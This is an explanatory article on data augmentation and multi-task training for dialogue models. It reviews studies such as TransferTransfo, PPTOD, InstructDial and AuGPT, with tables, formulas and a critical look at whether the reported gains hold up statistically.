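Visitors in MultiWOZ dialogues often want several things in one conversation, such as a hotel and then a taxi. Collecting dialogues for every combination would be expensive. To avoid this, in *On Task-Level Dialogue Composition of Generative Transformer Model*, Parthasarathi, Neelakantan and Narang (2020) created multi-task dialogues by placing part of one single-task dialogue in front of another. One version chose the two dialogues at random. Another used only combinations that occur in real dialogues and added real sentences in which visitors change the subject.

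The researchers trained a very small Transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2, from scratch on 2,150 single-task dialogues. Its replies in multi-task dialogues had a BLEU score of 7.17. Random joining raised this to 7.46 and matched joining to 7.78. Real multi-task dialogues helped more, with a score of 9.10 when they made up 1,884 of the 2,150 training dialogues. Adding the joined dialogues to all the real multi-task data lowered the score from 14.06 to 11.89.

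Parthasarathi and colleagues blame noise in the text before each reply. A dialogue made by joining separate ones can switch users halfway, so that someone who wanted a hotel for two people is suddenly travelling with five. A model trained on such dialogues may learn to ignore earlier turns, which would hurt it on real conversations, where those turns matter. When there were no real multi-task dialogues to train on, the joined ones helped slightly. The network had no pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how a modern pretrained model would respond.

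### Turns and dialogues written by a language model

A language model can use the conversation as context when it writes new text, which word edits and sentence-by-sentence translation cannot do. *Weakly Supervised Data Augmentation Through Prompting for Dialogue Understanding* uses this ability to create training data for classifiers that recognise the emotion or purpose of a remark in DailyDialog. GPT-J receives a real conversation without its last turn, along with the emotion to express, and writes a new last turn. Replacing only the last turn worked better than replacing several, because the real context kept GPT-J closer to the style of the dataset.

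GPT-J doesn't always produce the requested emotion. When prompted for a happy reply, it once wrote "You know, you seem quite different." A classifier trained on the real and generated examples checks each new turn, and the program discards the turn if the classifier confidently disagrees with the intended label. The program measures confidence by the Shannon entropy of the classifier's probabilities, in bits, where low entropy means high confidence.

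With four labels, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.24, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.85. The program discards disagreements with entropies in the lowest 80% and keeps the rest, since the classifier may be wrong about them. It then retrains the classifier and repeats these steps until the score stops improving.

An emotion classifier trained on a tenth of DailyDialog's real training data plus generated last turns reached an F1 score of 0.686 without filtering, above the previous best of 0.641, which used all the real data. Filtering raised the score further. The previous best came from a different classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. Spanish intent classification allows a more direct comparison. With 1% of the real Spanish examples, accuracy was 57.2% without augmentation, 73.7% with generated examples and 83.4% after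 filtering. With 10%, the three accuracies were 94.2%, 97.3% and 97.9%.

The method worked best with twice as much generated data as real data, and adding more lowered the score. For recognising a remark's purpose with 5% of the data, filtered augmentation raised accuracy from 81.7% to 83.2%, but F1 without the most common label fell from 0.809 to 0.765, apparently because the generated turns helped with the most common purpose at the expense of the others. On the emotion task, word edits did worse than no augmentation, in line with what Longpre and colleagues found.

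More recent work generates whole dialogues. *Can Large Language Models Generate Effective Datasets for Emotion Recognition in Conversations?* (2025) reports that classifiers trained first on generated conversations and then on real ones did about as well as, or better than, those trained on real ones alone. For *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B write a conversation between an ambulance crew and a patient for each of 4,417 real ambulance reports. Each report included a recorded diagnosis, so the label came from the report rather than the language model.

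They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with LoRA to predict the diagnosis as a conversation unfolds, and tested it on 60 conversations that people had acted out.

| Model and training data | Accuracy of the final diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no fine-tuning | 60.2% |
| 89 acted conversations | 64.0% |
| 4,417 generated conversations, simple prompt | 70.8% |
| 4,417 generated conversations, planned and checked | 77.8% |
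| The checked conversations plus the 89 acted ones | 82.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, no fine-tuning | 80.6% |

Training on generated dialogues helped far more here than training on 89 human ones, and training on both worked best. Qwen3-32B could already do the task nearly as well as the best fine-tuned model, so a model an eighth of its size probably learned some of that ability from its dialogues. A developer who can afford to run the larger model may not need to fine-tune. The test is small, so each conversation counts for 1.7 points.

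### Correcting popularity bias in film recommendations

Developers can also correct a skewed dataset by choosing the subject of each generated dialogue. In *Improving Conversational Recommendation Systems via Bias Analysis and Language-Model-Enhanced Data Augmentation* (2023), Wang, Rahmani and colleagues tried this on popularity bias, a recommender's tendency to keep suggesting the films already mentioned most. The ReDial dataset has 8,103 training conversations about films, but 27% of its 6,112 films never appear in them. In TG-ReDial, a Chinese dataset with 31,985 films, 65% never appear.

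GPT-3.5 wrote a conversation about each film from its title and one example dialogue. The researchers compared adding all of these conversations to the training data with a method called PopNudge. For each real dialogue in a training batch, PopNudge adds k generated ones about less popular films, favoring the more popular of those films.

They measured popularity bias by multiplying the share of popular films in a list of recommendations by a sum that gives more weight to popular films near the top:

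$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{popular films in the list}}{\text{all films in the list}}\times\sum_{\text{popular films}}\frac{1}{\log(\text{rank})+1}$$

With natural logarithms, a list of ten films, two of them popular, scores 0.32 if the popular films are at the top and 0.12 if they are at the bottom. The table shows results for four recommenders on ReDial with k = 5. Hit@10 is the share of cases in which the right film is in the top ten.

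| Recommender | Hit@10 before | Hit@10 with PopNudge | Bias before | Bias with PopNudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDial's own model | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| KGSF | 4.1% | 4.6% | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| KBRD | 3.9% | 4.8% | 0.124 | 0.148 |
| TG-ReDial's own model | 3.8% | 5.4% | 0.131 | 0.137 |

All four recommenders became more accurate, but bias fell only in the weakest one and rose in the other three. On the Chinese dataset, the same setting raised Hit@10 for two recommenders and lowered it for the other two. Bias also fell for two and rose for two. The paper's conclusion that the method effectively mitigates bias is too strong.

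PopNudge's design helps explain the result. With k = 5 on ReDial, every film appears in the training data, but the method deliberately preserves the natural pattern in which a few films get most of the mentions. Similarly, adding bookings for trains to towns that MultiWOZ never mentions would leave Cambridge the most common destination. OLISIA's even sampling removes the skew, but it may make a recommender less accurate, since popular films are often what people want.

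Wang and colleagues acknowledge that each generated conversation discusses only one film, unlike most real ones, and that they did not evaluate the recommenders' written replies.

### The generator's habits and the filters

Generated dialogues can replace a dataset's quirks with those of the model that wrote them. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compared machine-written conversations between adults and children with real transcripts. The machine-written ones had very long utterances, complex and highly grammatical sentences, and a narrower range of constructions. A model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a moderate number of real transcripts, produced dialogues much closer to natural speech than a much larger model did when prompted. *DialogueForge* (2025) found that the quality of simulated conversations falls as they get longer.

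Prompt rules that make generated dialogues more orderly can also make them more alike, without making them much better training data. Ge and colleagues measured similarity with Self-BLEU, the overlap between the dialogues in a generated set. Adding professional rules to their simple prompt raised Self-BLEU from 40 to 66, and raised an ambulance professional's rating of the dialogues' structure from 1.85 to 2.91 out of 5. But the diagnostic model trained on the more orderly dialogues improved by only 0.1 points in one training setup and 2.3 in the other.

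The amount of filtering varies widely. *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices* (2025) describes using GPT-4o mini to expand 123 real teaching dialogues to 1,415, showing it three of them at a time, and removing only dialogues in the wrong format. This filter would not catch factual errors or large numbers of nearly identical dialogues.

Ge and colleagues checked the generated dialogues in three ways. A program compared the medical terms in each dialogue with those in the ambulance report and flagged any that were missing or invented. Another checked that the topics followed an allowed order, and a language model criticised the style. The generator had to revise its text until it passed the first two checks. Removing the checks made the dialogues less faithful to the reports and the diagnostic model less accurate.

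The checks also make mistakes. When the researchers planted invented terms, the program caught 86% of them, and 82% of its warnings were right. But the tool that extracts terms finds only 62% of those in a text, so errors involving the rest can go undetected. Of the style criticisms, 77% were correct, and some of the others cited rules that don't exist. Language models can also be poor judges of realism. They rated 78% of utterances in dialogues from an older method, NoteChat, as realistic, while the ambulance professional accepted only 35%.

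### Aiming at the model's errors

Most of these methods produce more examples of every kind, including those the model already handles. Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, instead generate examples for the mistakes a fine-tuned model makes on validation data. A language model writes a probable cause for each of 50 wrong answers. The system groups similar causes, writes a plan for each group, and creates variations of training examples that follow the plan. A second language model scores the new examples from 1 to 10 and sends back batches that score below 7, up to three times. The validation examples themselves never enter the training data.

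They tested this method on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and compared it with AugGPT, which only paraphrases. The table shows accuracy with 300 training examples.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Paraphrases | Examples aimed at errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC) | 47.3% | 45.7% | 50.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.4% | 18.7% | 28.4% |
| Choosing a sentence's ending (HellaSwag) | 24.6% | 27.6% | 32.6% |
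| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 60.6% | 59.6% | 63.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 9.4% | 18.8% | 12.5% |

Paraphrases lowered the score on three of the five tasks, while examples targeting errors raised it on all five. Paraphrases did better than the targeted examples only on programming, where the scores are consistent with a test of 32 problems, so the difference is probably two problems.

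With 1,000 examples, Song and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 32% over ordinary fine-tuning. Most of it comes from HellaSwag, where accuracy rose from 24.2% to 51.2%. HellaSwag questions have four options, so the ordinary model did no better than guessing. The average relative gain on the other three tasks was about 5%. Removing the quality checks lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on HellaSwag and 0.3 on ARC, and leaving out the error patterns lowered it by 3.8 and 0.3.

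None of these tasks is a conversation, but the procedure would suit the train assistant, which tends to fill in Cambridge when a traveller names no destination. A validation set that deliberately includes such travellers would expose the error. One drawn at random from MultiWOZ might contain too few of them to reveal the pattern. After finding the error, the developer could generate dialogues in which the destination slot stays empty and the clerk asks where the traveller wants to go.

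## Does training on several tasks at once reduce overfitting and bias?

Unlike paraphrases and generated dialogues, which change the training examples, multi-task training changes what the model has to do with them. A developer can add an auxiliary task on the same dialogues, such as picking the true next reply from a list, or train one model on many dialogue datasets at once. An auxiliary task adds no new dialogues, but joint training can multiply the amount of data a thousandfold, which makes it harder to tell whether its benefits come from the extra tasks or the extra data.

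### The summed loss

In both cases, the model minimises a weighted sum of losses:

$$L(\theta,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,L_k(\theta,\phi_k)$$

K is the number of tasks, and w_k is the weight of task k. All tasks share the parameters θ, while φ_k belongs to task k alone and is often a small output layer. Some models have no φ_k and instead receive the task name in the input.

The argument for this loss is that θ has to work for every task. Suppose writing replies has a weight of 2 and picking the true reply has a weight of 1. If an update that stores the wording of one conversation lowers the writing loss by 0.05 but raises the picking loss by 0.12, the weighted sum rises by 0.02, so training avoids the update. An update that helps the model understand the visitor's request probably lowers both losses.

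But summing the losses only discourages memorisation that harms another task. If the update leaves the picking loss unchanged, the total still falls by 0.10, so the summed loss doesn't discourage the update. A network with 80 parameters for every training token has enough capacity for many such updates. When the auxiliary task uses the same dialogues, memorisation can even lower both losses, since a model that remembers the clerk's reply can also pick it from a list.

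Joint training on many datasets has a different weakness. If the model can tell which dataset a conversation comes from, it can learn separate behaviour for each one. For example, it can write "Cambridge" in conversations that look like MultiWOZ and chat about pets in those that look like PersonaChat, and the summed loss does not penalise this. Clarke and colleagues saw a version of this problem when the bird-name requests they added tied the old-fashioned style more firmly to one user's name.

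### Picking the true reply

Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019), in *TransferTransfo*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, on PersonaChat with these two tasks and weights. For the picking task, they placed the true reply and a few randomly chosen ones after the same conversation, and a small output layer scored each candidate. If the true reply scores 2 and three others score 0, the true reply's softmax probability is 71%, and the loss is 0.34.

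On the private test set of ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest, the model's perplexity was 16.28, compared with 29.8 for the best baseline. It picked the true reply from 20 candidates in 80.7% of cases, compared with 55.2% for the best baseline. According to *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (2020), the model came first in the contest's automated evaluation and second in the human evaluation.

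These results don't measure the effect of the picking task, because Wolf and colleagues did not publish a version without it. Much of the improvement could come from GPT's pretraining on 7,000 books. Wolf and colleagues also suggest that perplexity was low partly because PersonaChat's conversations open with similar greetings and speakers copy from their character descriptions.

Budzianowski and Vulić used the same pair of losses on MultiWOZ, also without testing the reply loss alone. They tried candidate sets of 1, 2, 4 and 6 replies and chose 2, but did not publish the scores. If the set includes the true reply, a set of 1 leaves nothing to pick, so choosing 2 is weak evidence that the picking task helped. Their models did about as well as an older task-specific system.

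### Four auxiliary tasks on GPT-2

In *An Empirical Study of Multitask Learning to Improve Open Domain Dialogue Systems*, Farahani and Johansson (2023) tested other auxiliary tasks. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on the same dialogues, with and without each task. For two tasks, they moved some of the utterances in 15% of the dialogues, and the model had to detect which tokens were out of place or restore the right ones. For the other two, they changed 15% of the tokens in a dialogue, and the model had to detect the changes or restore the original tokens.

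The motivation was earlier evidence that such models hardly react to scrambled conversations, as He and Liu found after fine-tuning. A model that has to notice a misplaced utterance should pay more attention to order. These are the results on DailyDialog:

| Auxiliary task | Small model, perplexity | Small model, BLEU | Medium model, perplexity | Medium model, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.46 | 1.19 | 10.34 | 2.60 |
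| Detect moved utterances | 11.45 | 1.11 | 9.96 | 2.39 |
| Restore moved utterances | 11.61 | 0.98 | 10.19 | 2.07 |
| Detect changed words | 11.48 | 1.37 | 10.66 | 2.46 |
| Restore changed words | 11.86 | 1.00 | 10.55 | 1.89 |

The best result was a 3.7% fall in perplexity for the medium model, but every auxiliary task lowered that model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human references. On PersonaChat, the best of 16 variants lowered perplexity by 0.7% for the small model and 0.2% for the medium one. The task of restoring changed words raised perplexity in all ten settings across the two datasets.

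Farahani and Johansson attribute the failure of the restoring tasks to GPT-2 seeing only the text to the left of each token, whereas BERT, which popularised this kind of task, sees both sides. Their abstract reports small but consistent improvements, and their conclusion reports substantial ones from combining tasks. The table supports neither claim, because the changes go in both directions and each row tests one task alone. They did not measure whether the models had become more sensitive to the order of the conversation, which was the purpose of the tasks.

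### Twelve datasets and Reddit

Joint training on other data has a longer record of gains. Constantin, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Multi-task learning to improve natural language understanding*, trained a network from scratch to interpret flight requests that a program had generated from templates and, at the same time, to predict the next line in 14 million pairs of film subtitles. The two tasks shared the part of the network that reads the input but had separate parts for writing the output.

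The subtitles raised the F1 score on real requests from 80.76% to 84.98% with 212 templates, but by at most about half a point with 832. The subtitles probably supplied some of the varied wording that a pretrained model already has.

Shuster, Ju and colleagues (2019), in *The Dialogue Dodecathlon*, tested joint training on a much larger scale. Their twelve datasets include DailyDialog, film scripts, Ubuntu support chats and conversations about images. The smallest has 4,353 training utterances and the largest, from the discussion site Reddit, about 2.2 billion. They trained a network on Reddit first, then compared several ways of continuing the training by their validation perplexity.

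| Training | Mean of twelve datasets | DailyDialog | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target dataset only, no pretraining | 49.5 | 37.8 | 35.8 |
| Reddit only | 26.5 | 18.2 | 31.1 |
| Reddit, then the target dataset | 17.1 | 10.4 | 17.3 |
| Reddit, then all twelve | 19.1 | 11.8 | 23.3 |
| Reddit, then all twelve, then the target dataset | 16.8 | 10.2 | 17.2 |
| All datasets except the target | 31.1 | 15.5 | 30.8 |

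Training on all twelve datasets before the target dataset lowered the mean score from 17.1 to 16.8. More than half of this small improvement came from the Reddit score. Without Reddit, the mean fell only from 16.1 to 16.0. The smallest dataset, which should benefit most from the other datasets, stayed at 10.0.

The small gain also depended on the weights w_k. When Ubuntu had no more weight than any other dataset in the joint training, perplexity after the final fine-tuning was 18.2, worse than without joint training. Perplexity improved to 17.2 when Ubuntu examples were 50 times as frequent as those from each other dataset, a setup close to training on Ubuntu alone.

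Shuster and colleagues foresaw that a model could "cheat" by detecting the dataset and switching to a habit learned for it. They therefore trained the model on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out, for which it had learned no such habit. The mean perplexity was 31.1, worse than after training on Reddit alone, but only because it includes 106.3 for the test on Reddit. Across the other eleven datasets, the mean is 24.2, compared with 26.4 after training on Reddit alone. Joint training therefore helps somewhat on an unseen dataset, though far less than fine-tuning on that dataset's own dialogues.

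### Cues that give away the dataset

In *Can You Put it All Together*, Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020) found a model using such a cue. They combined ConvAI2, an extension of PersonaChat for talking about oneself, with Wizard of Wikipedia, for informed discussion, and EmpatheticDialogues, for responding to feelings. Every ConvAI2 conversation begins with a description of the speaker's character, and every Wizard of Wikipedia conversation begins with a topic. A model can therefore learn to reply in the style of ConvAI2 whenever it sees a character description, whatever the other person has just written.

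Their 256-million-parameter model chooses its replies from the training utterances instead of writing them, so the researchers could count how often it drew on each dataset. They tested it on BlendedSkillTalk, their own collection of about 5,000 conversations that mix the three skills. All the conversations include character descriptions.

To remove the cue, they started every training conversation with both a character description and a topic, paired using an existing list that linked characters to topics. For EmpatheticDialogues, they picked the character whose description shared the most words with the opening utterance.

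| Source of the chosen replies | Original training data | Every conversation has both cues | Both cues, plus training on BlendedSkillTalk | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 64.4% | 38.9% | 48.1% | 43.7% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 11.3% | 29.4% | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 24.2% | 31.6% | 30.5% | 35.7% |

The last column is the share of annotations in which crowd workers labelled a BlendedSkillTalk utterance as showing the matching skill, so it is only a rough target. Removing the cue brought the model much closer to that target.

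The ordinary tests did not reveal the bias. Adding the extra descriptions and topics to the three original test sets changed no score by more than 0.1 points, because the cue in those tests points to the right dataset. If a developer merges MultiWOZ with train bookings from another country, different slot names, such as "destination" and "to_city", could hide the model's bias toward Cambridge in the same way. Using the same slot names, prompt format and opening lines for both corpora removes the easiest cues.

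Training on several tasks at once does not remove all of these biases. Smith and colleagues also trained BERT to predict which dataset an utterance came from, after removing the descriptions and topics, and used its prediction to pick one of three specialised models for each reply. This system chose the true reply in 79.4% of cases on average, compared with 69.0% when a specialised model was picked at random. The wording alone therefore reveals much about which dataset a conversation came from.

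When the researchers added wrong replies from the other two datasets to each list of candidates, the jointly trained model scored 79.5% on average and the three specialised models 76.8%. They interpret this as resilience to varied distractors, but the same ability to recognise which dataset a text comes from may explain it. The true reply always comes from the same dataset as the conversation, so a model with this ability can rule out most of the added candidates.

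Joint training with the cues removed helped on BlendedSkillTalk. After further training on the mixed conversations, the model picked the true reply in 83.8% of cases, compared with 81.7% for the best model that started from a single skill and 79.2% for one trained only on BlendedSkillTalk. People who chatted with the models rated the jointly trained one 3.6 out of 5 overall and the BlendedSkillTalk-only one 3.3, a gap about as large as the margin of error. The paper does not give these scores for a model that kept the cues, so the effect of removing them is unknown apart from the shift in sources.

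### Eighty dialogues after eleven corpora

Su, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Pre-Training for Plug-and-Play Task-Oriented Dialogue System*, trained a model called PPTOD on several tasks at once, then fine-tuned it on very small datasets. PPTOD starts from T5, a model that turns one text into another. They first trained it on eleven task-oriented dialogue datasets with 2.3 million utterances in total.

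Su and colleagues trained one model on a mixture of dialogue collections to recognise the intent, write the dialogue state, decide the clerk's next action, and write the reply. No collection had labels for all four tasks, so they put an instruction such as "translate dialogue to belief state" in front of each example, which let every collection contribute whatever labels it had. They then fine-tuned the model on as little as 1% of MultiWOZ, about 80 dialogues.

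They also trained versions on only one kind of label. All versions in the table use the smallest T5, which has about 60 million parameters. The intent column gives results on BANKING77 with ten examples per intent.

| Labels in the extra training | Joint goal accuracy, 1% of MultiWOZ | Joint goal accuracy, all of MultiWOZ | Success rate, 1% of MultiWOZ | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.4% | 50.6% | 36.1% | 75.1% |
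| Intents | 18.5% | 50.7% | 40.5% | 78.2% |
| Dialogue states | 27.9% | 51.5% | 46.4% | 76.0% |
| Clerk's actions | 19.3% | 50.8% | 48.2% | 75.4% |
| Replies | 17.8% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 75.6% |
| All four | 27.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% | 78.9% |

The extra training raised joint goal accuracy by 10 points with 80 dialogues and by about 1 point with the whole dataset. The gains from outside intent data for BERT followed the same pattern.

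The improvement in predicting dialogue states came entirely from training on other dialogues labeled with dialogue states, and adding the other three tasks neither helped nor hurt. But success rate, which depends on several skills, was 2.7 points higher after training on all four tasks than after training on the best single one. PPTOD's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from training on a related corpus, though it is also convenient that one model can do all four tasks.

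Two of the eleven collections, CamRest676 and WOZ, cover restaurants in Cambridge, as MultiWOZ does. Some of the gain on MultiWOZ may come from names and slots the model had already seen in those collections, which would not help an assistant for a foreign railway.

### Instructions as a counterweight

In PPTOD, a short fixed phrase identifies the task. For *InstructDial*, Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022) instead gave the model written instructions, in several wordings, for each of 48 dialogue tasks built from 59 datasets. They tested it on tasks it had never trained on, such as choosing the most relevant of four replies.

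They expected the model to infer the task from the look of the data and ignore the instruction, so they used many conversations for more than one task. The same input then called for different outputs depending on the instruction. They also added two tasks about the instructions. In one, the model selects the instruction that links a given input and output. In the other, it answers yes or no to whether a given instruction would lead to that output.

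The main model, with 406 million parameters, chose the most relevant reply in 66.7% of cases. This fell to 44.5% without the two added tasks, and to 23.0%, about the same as guessing, when task names replaced instructions. But removing the added tasks barely changed the score for checking a reply against evidence (35.4%, compared with 35.6% with them), and it slightly improved replies based on background text.

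With ten examples per intent on BANKING77, the model reached 84.3% accuracy. Zhang, Liang and colleagues reached 84.8% by fine-tuning RoBERTa directly on the same number of examples, with no training on dialogue tasks. On 1% of MultiWOZ, the model's joint goal accuracy was 29.2%, about the same as the 29.7% of a PPTOD model half its size. The broad training helped most when the model had seen no examples from the target dataset, raising accuracy on BANKING77 from 14.7% to 58.0%.

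Gupta and colleagues also found that performance on new tasks rose steeply until the model had trained on 20 to 25 tasks, then more slowly. Each task came with up to 5,000 examples, so a model trained on more tasks also had more training data. But a few extra tasks made the model worse at predicting how people would rate a reply.

### More tasks or more data

Researchers can separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data by changing the mix of tasks while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, did this in 751 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3 and Mistral models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For their main dataset, a language model turned papers on how the brain controls movement into eight types of exercise, including definitions, multiple choice, critiques of methods, and "multi-hop" questions that need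 several facts. Every run used 6,000 training examples, divided equally among the chosen types, which never included the type used for testing.

They first point out a problem with studies that count tasks. Suppose the accuracy y after training on a set of tasks M depends on an effect β_S for each task S and a bonus γ for every task added:

$$y(M)=\mu+\sum_{S\in M}\beta_S+\gamma\,|M|$$

Raising γ by 1 and lowering every β_S by 1 leaves y unchanged for every mixture, so no experiment can distinguish a benefit from having more tasks from a benefit of the average task. If three tasks change accuracy by +3, +3 and −2 points, accuracy rises by an average of 1.3 points per added task. Training on all three raises accuracy by 4 points, but leaving out the harmful task raises the total gain to 6.

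In the experiments, the choice of tasks explained 77% of the variation in Qwen3-32B's accuracy on held-out mixtures, and the number of tasks explained 11%. Training on all seven other types raised accuracy on multi-hop questions only from 20% to 22%. Dropping three of those types, including critiques, raised it to 34%. As with MultiWOZ and SpokenWOZ, the effects also depended on direction. Training on definitions helped with multi-hop questions, but training on multi-hop questions made the model worse at definitions.

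The chosen mixtures lowered accuracy on the remaining tasks by 2.4 points on average, so they suit a developer who cares about only one task. The results were scored automatically by their similarity to machine-written answers, and none of the tasks was a conversation.

Other experiments outside dialogue also found that the choice of tasks to combine matters. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, report that programming and mathematics help each other, while programming and creative writing interfere. *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that mixing abilities helps when data are scarce and causes conflicts when they are plentiful. The amount of mixed-in data mattered more than the ratio, as one would expect if much of the benefit came from having more data.

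Of these dialogue comparisons, only Farahani and Johansson's GPT-2 study uses the same conversations with and without the auxiliary tasks, and the tasks added almost nothing. PPTOD and InstructDial gained far more, but they also added hundreds of thousands of examples.

### Models that already know many tasks

The models developers download today have usually been trained on a wide range of instructions and conversations. T5 and GPT-2 had not been, so PPTOD's joint training added a breadth that a 2026 model may already have. Recent results on adding more multi-task training are mixed.

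*TurnWise* (2026) compares how well models do in one exchange and in a longer conversation. Fine-tuning on machine-written conversations narrowed the gap by up to 12.8 points but lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and of following precise instructions. The paper suggests this is because fine-tuning copies the weaknesses of the model that wrote the conversations. Preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, narrowed the gap by up to 9.2 points and left those abilities mostly intact. With the same amount of added data, the *TurnWise* conversations alone gave better results than a mixture of them and conversations from a simpler method.

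Adding every available conversation can harm a booking assistant in particular. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026), training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a whole pool of noisy conversations lowered a quality score for task-oriented dialogue from 7.12 to 6.61. Training on a subset chosen for broad coverage and consistency within each conversation kept the score at 7.12, so careful selection prevented the drop but did not improve the score.

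Training on longer conversations doesn't reliably make a model better at them either. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to call outside programs, such as a timetable search. With the amount of training data controlled, one version trained only on single requests and another only on multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn version got worse at multi-turn tests, while the single-request version scored about the same as before on those tests and improved slightly on single requests. The paper's explanation is that the quality of the recorded conversations and their fit to the test matter more than their number.

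Tuning the proportions of a large mixture of datasets brings modest gains. *DynamixSFT* adjusts how often a model trains on each of 16 instruction datasets according to how much each is currently helping, and it improved results across ten benchmarks by at most 2.2%. A developer with one small dialogue dataset has more to gain from checking whether any single added dataset makes the target task worse, as critiques did for multi-hop questions. Siboni and Rostami needed only about 24 short training runs to find which datasets hurt performance.

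## Which remedies hold up when they are tested in one system?

A remedy that helps on its own may add little to a system that already uses others. Kulhánek and colleagues checked this with AuGPT, their GPT-2 booking assistant, which combines related corpora, back-translation and an auxiliary task. They removed the parts one at a time and scored each version on MultiWOZ's test set and in conversations with a simulated user.

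### How AuGPT works

One network, the smallest GPT-2, writes both the dialogue state b for a conversation c and, after the database search, the reply r:

$$p(r\mid c)=\sum_b p\bigl(r\mid \mathrm{Query}(b),\,b,\,c\bigr)\,p(b\mid c)$$

Query(b) is the search result for state b. There are far too many possible states to sum over, so AuGPT generates one state by taking the most probable token at each step, and bases its reply on that state. It samples the reply's tokens from the more probable ones, which varies the wording.

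Kulhánek and colleagues trained the model on Taskmaster-1 (12,215 dialogues) and Schema-Guided Dialogue (22,825) before fine-tuning it on MultiWOZ. Together, the first two datasets have about four times as many dialogues as MultiWOZ's training set. The datasets use different names for the same thing, such as "restaurant-food" and "restaurant-type", so the researchers matched the names by hand to create a shared set of 22 domains and 135 slots. They also replaced labels like "leaveAt" with ordinary words ("leave at") that GPT-2 learned in pretraining.

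The back-translation uses ten languages, from Albanian to Swedish, chosen from 41 for their translation quality. Each time an example comes up in training, a program picks the visitor's line at random from the original and its ten paraphrases. The clerk's reply apparently stays as recorded, so the paraphrases don't give the model a second acceptable answer to any request.

The auxiliary task is to detect corrupted examples. A program corrupts half of each training batch by swapping in a dialogue state from another conversation, swapping in another reply, or replacing every value in the state with a different valid one. SOLOIST, the GPT-2 system that AuGPT builds on, already used the first two changes. AuGPT adds the third, which is harder to spot because the state still concerns the right subject. If the traveller asked for Cambridge and the state now contains Birmingham, the model has to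 compare the two to detect the error.

However, the skew in MultiWOZ gives the model a shortcut. Cambridge is the destination in half of the intact train states, but after the third change it would be the destination in only about 4%, because it can replace only another city and would do so one time in 12. The word "Cambridge" alone is therefore good evidence that a state is intact, and the task may do little to stop the model from using it to guess.

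AuGPT also uses unlikelihood loss, which penalises the model for giving a high probability to words it has already used. A probability p on such a word adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss, so a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01 and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The total loss is the unweighted sum of all the parts. Kulhánek and colleagues dropped about 30% of the training data because the labels contradicted the task the visitor had received.

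### Removing one part at a time

The simulated user comes from ConvLab-2, a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems. A BERT model interprets the assistant's replies, hand-written rules decide what the user wants next, and templates supply the wording. Each version of AuGPT had 1,000 conversations with it. These are the success rates:

| Version | MultiWOZ 2.1 test set | Simulated user |
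|---|---|---|
| Full AuGPT | 67.3% | 60.1% |
| Without related corpora | 62.7% | 59.8% |
| Without back-translation | 61.7% | 58.2% |
| Without the corruption task | 64.5% | 57.1% |
| With SOLOIST's corruption task | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Without unlikelihood loss | 66.9% | 59.3% |
| Without the data filter | 64.0% | 57.7% |
| Without the filter or unlikelihood loss | 69.1% | 58.4% |
| With two more auxiliary tasks | 66.2% | 59.2% |

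On the test set, back-translation and the related corpora mattered most. Removing either lowered BLEU from 17.2 to about 15. With the simulated user, the related corpora made almost no difference, and the corruption task mattered most. The two auxiliary tasks of predicting the user's intent and the system's next action didn't help on either test, so Kulhánek and colleagues left them out.

Filtering the data raised success with the simulated user by 2.4 points. On the test set, filtering raised the score by 3.3 points when AuGPT used the unlikelihood loss and lowered it by 2.2 points when it didn't.

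### How much of this is chance

With 1,000 conversations per version and a success rate p of about 60%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.6\times0.4}{1000}}\approx0.022$$

or 2.2 percentage points. Removing the related corpora cost 0.3 points, removing back-translation 1.9 and removing the corruption task 3.0. Even the largest of these is only 1.4 standard errors, and a gap would have to reach about 4.4 points to be reasonably clear. To confirm a true gap of 1.9 points at that standard, each version would need about 5,300 conversations.

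The nine simulator scores also look like noise. Their standard deviation is 1.0 point, while nine identical systems would typically differ by about 1.5 points by chance. Kulhánek and colleagues chose their final version because it had the best simulator score, so the choice was close to arbitrary. However, they did avoid picking the version that happened to score best on the test set, at 69.1%.

The test-set gaps are more convincing. All versions answered the same 1,000 dialogues, and the error in each gap would be about 2.1 points if their results were independent. It is probably smaller, since an easy dialogue is easy for every version. Removing related corpora lowered the score by 4.6 points and removing back-translation lowered it by 5.6, both more than twice the 2.1-point error. The 2.8-point drop without the corruption task is less than twice that error. This calculation covers variation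 from the choice of test dialogues but not variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one score per version.

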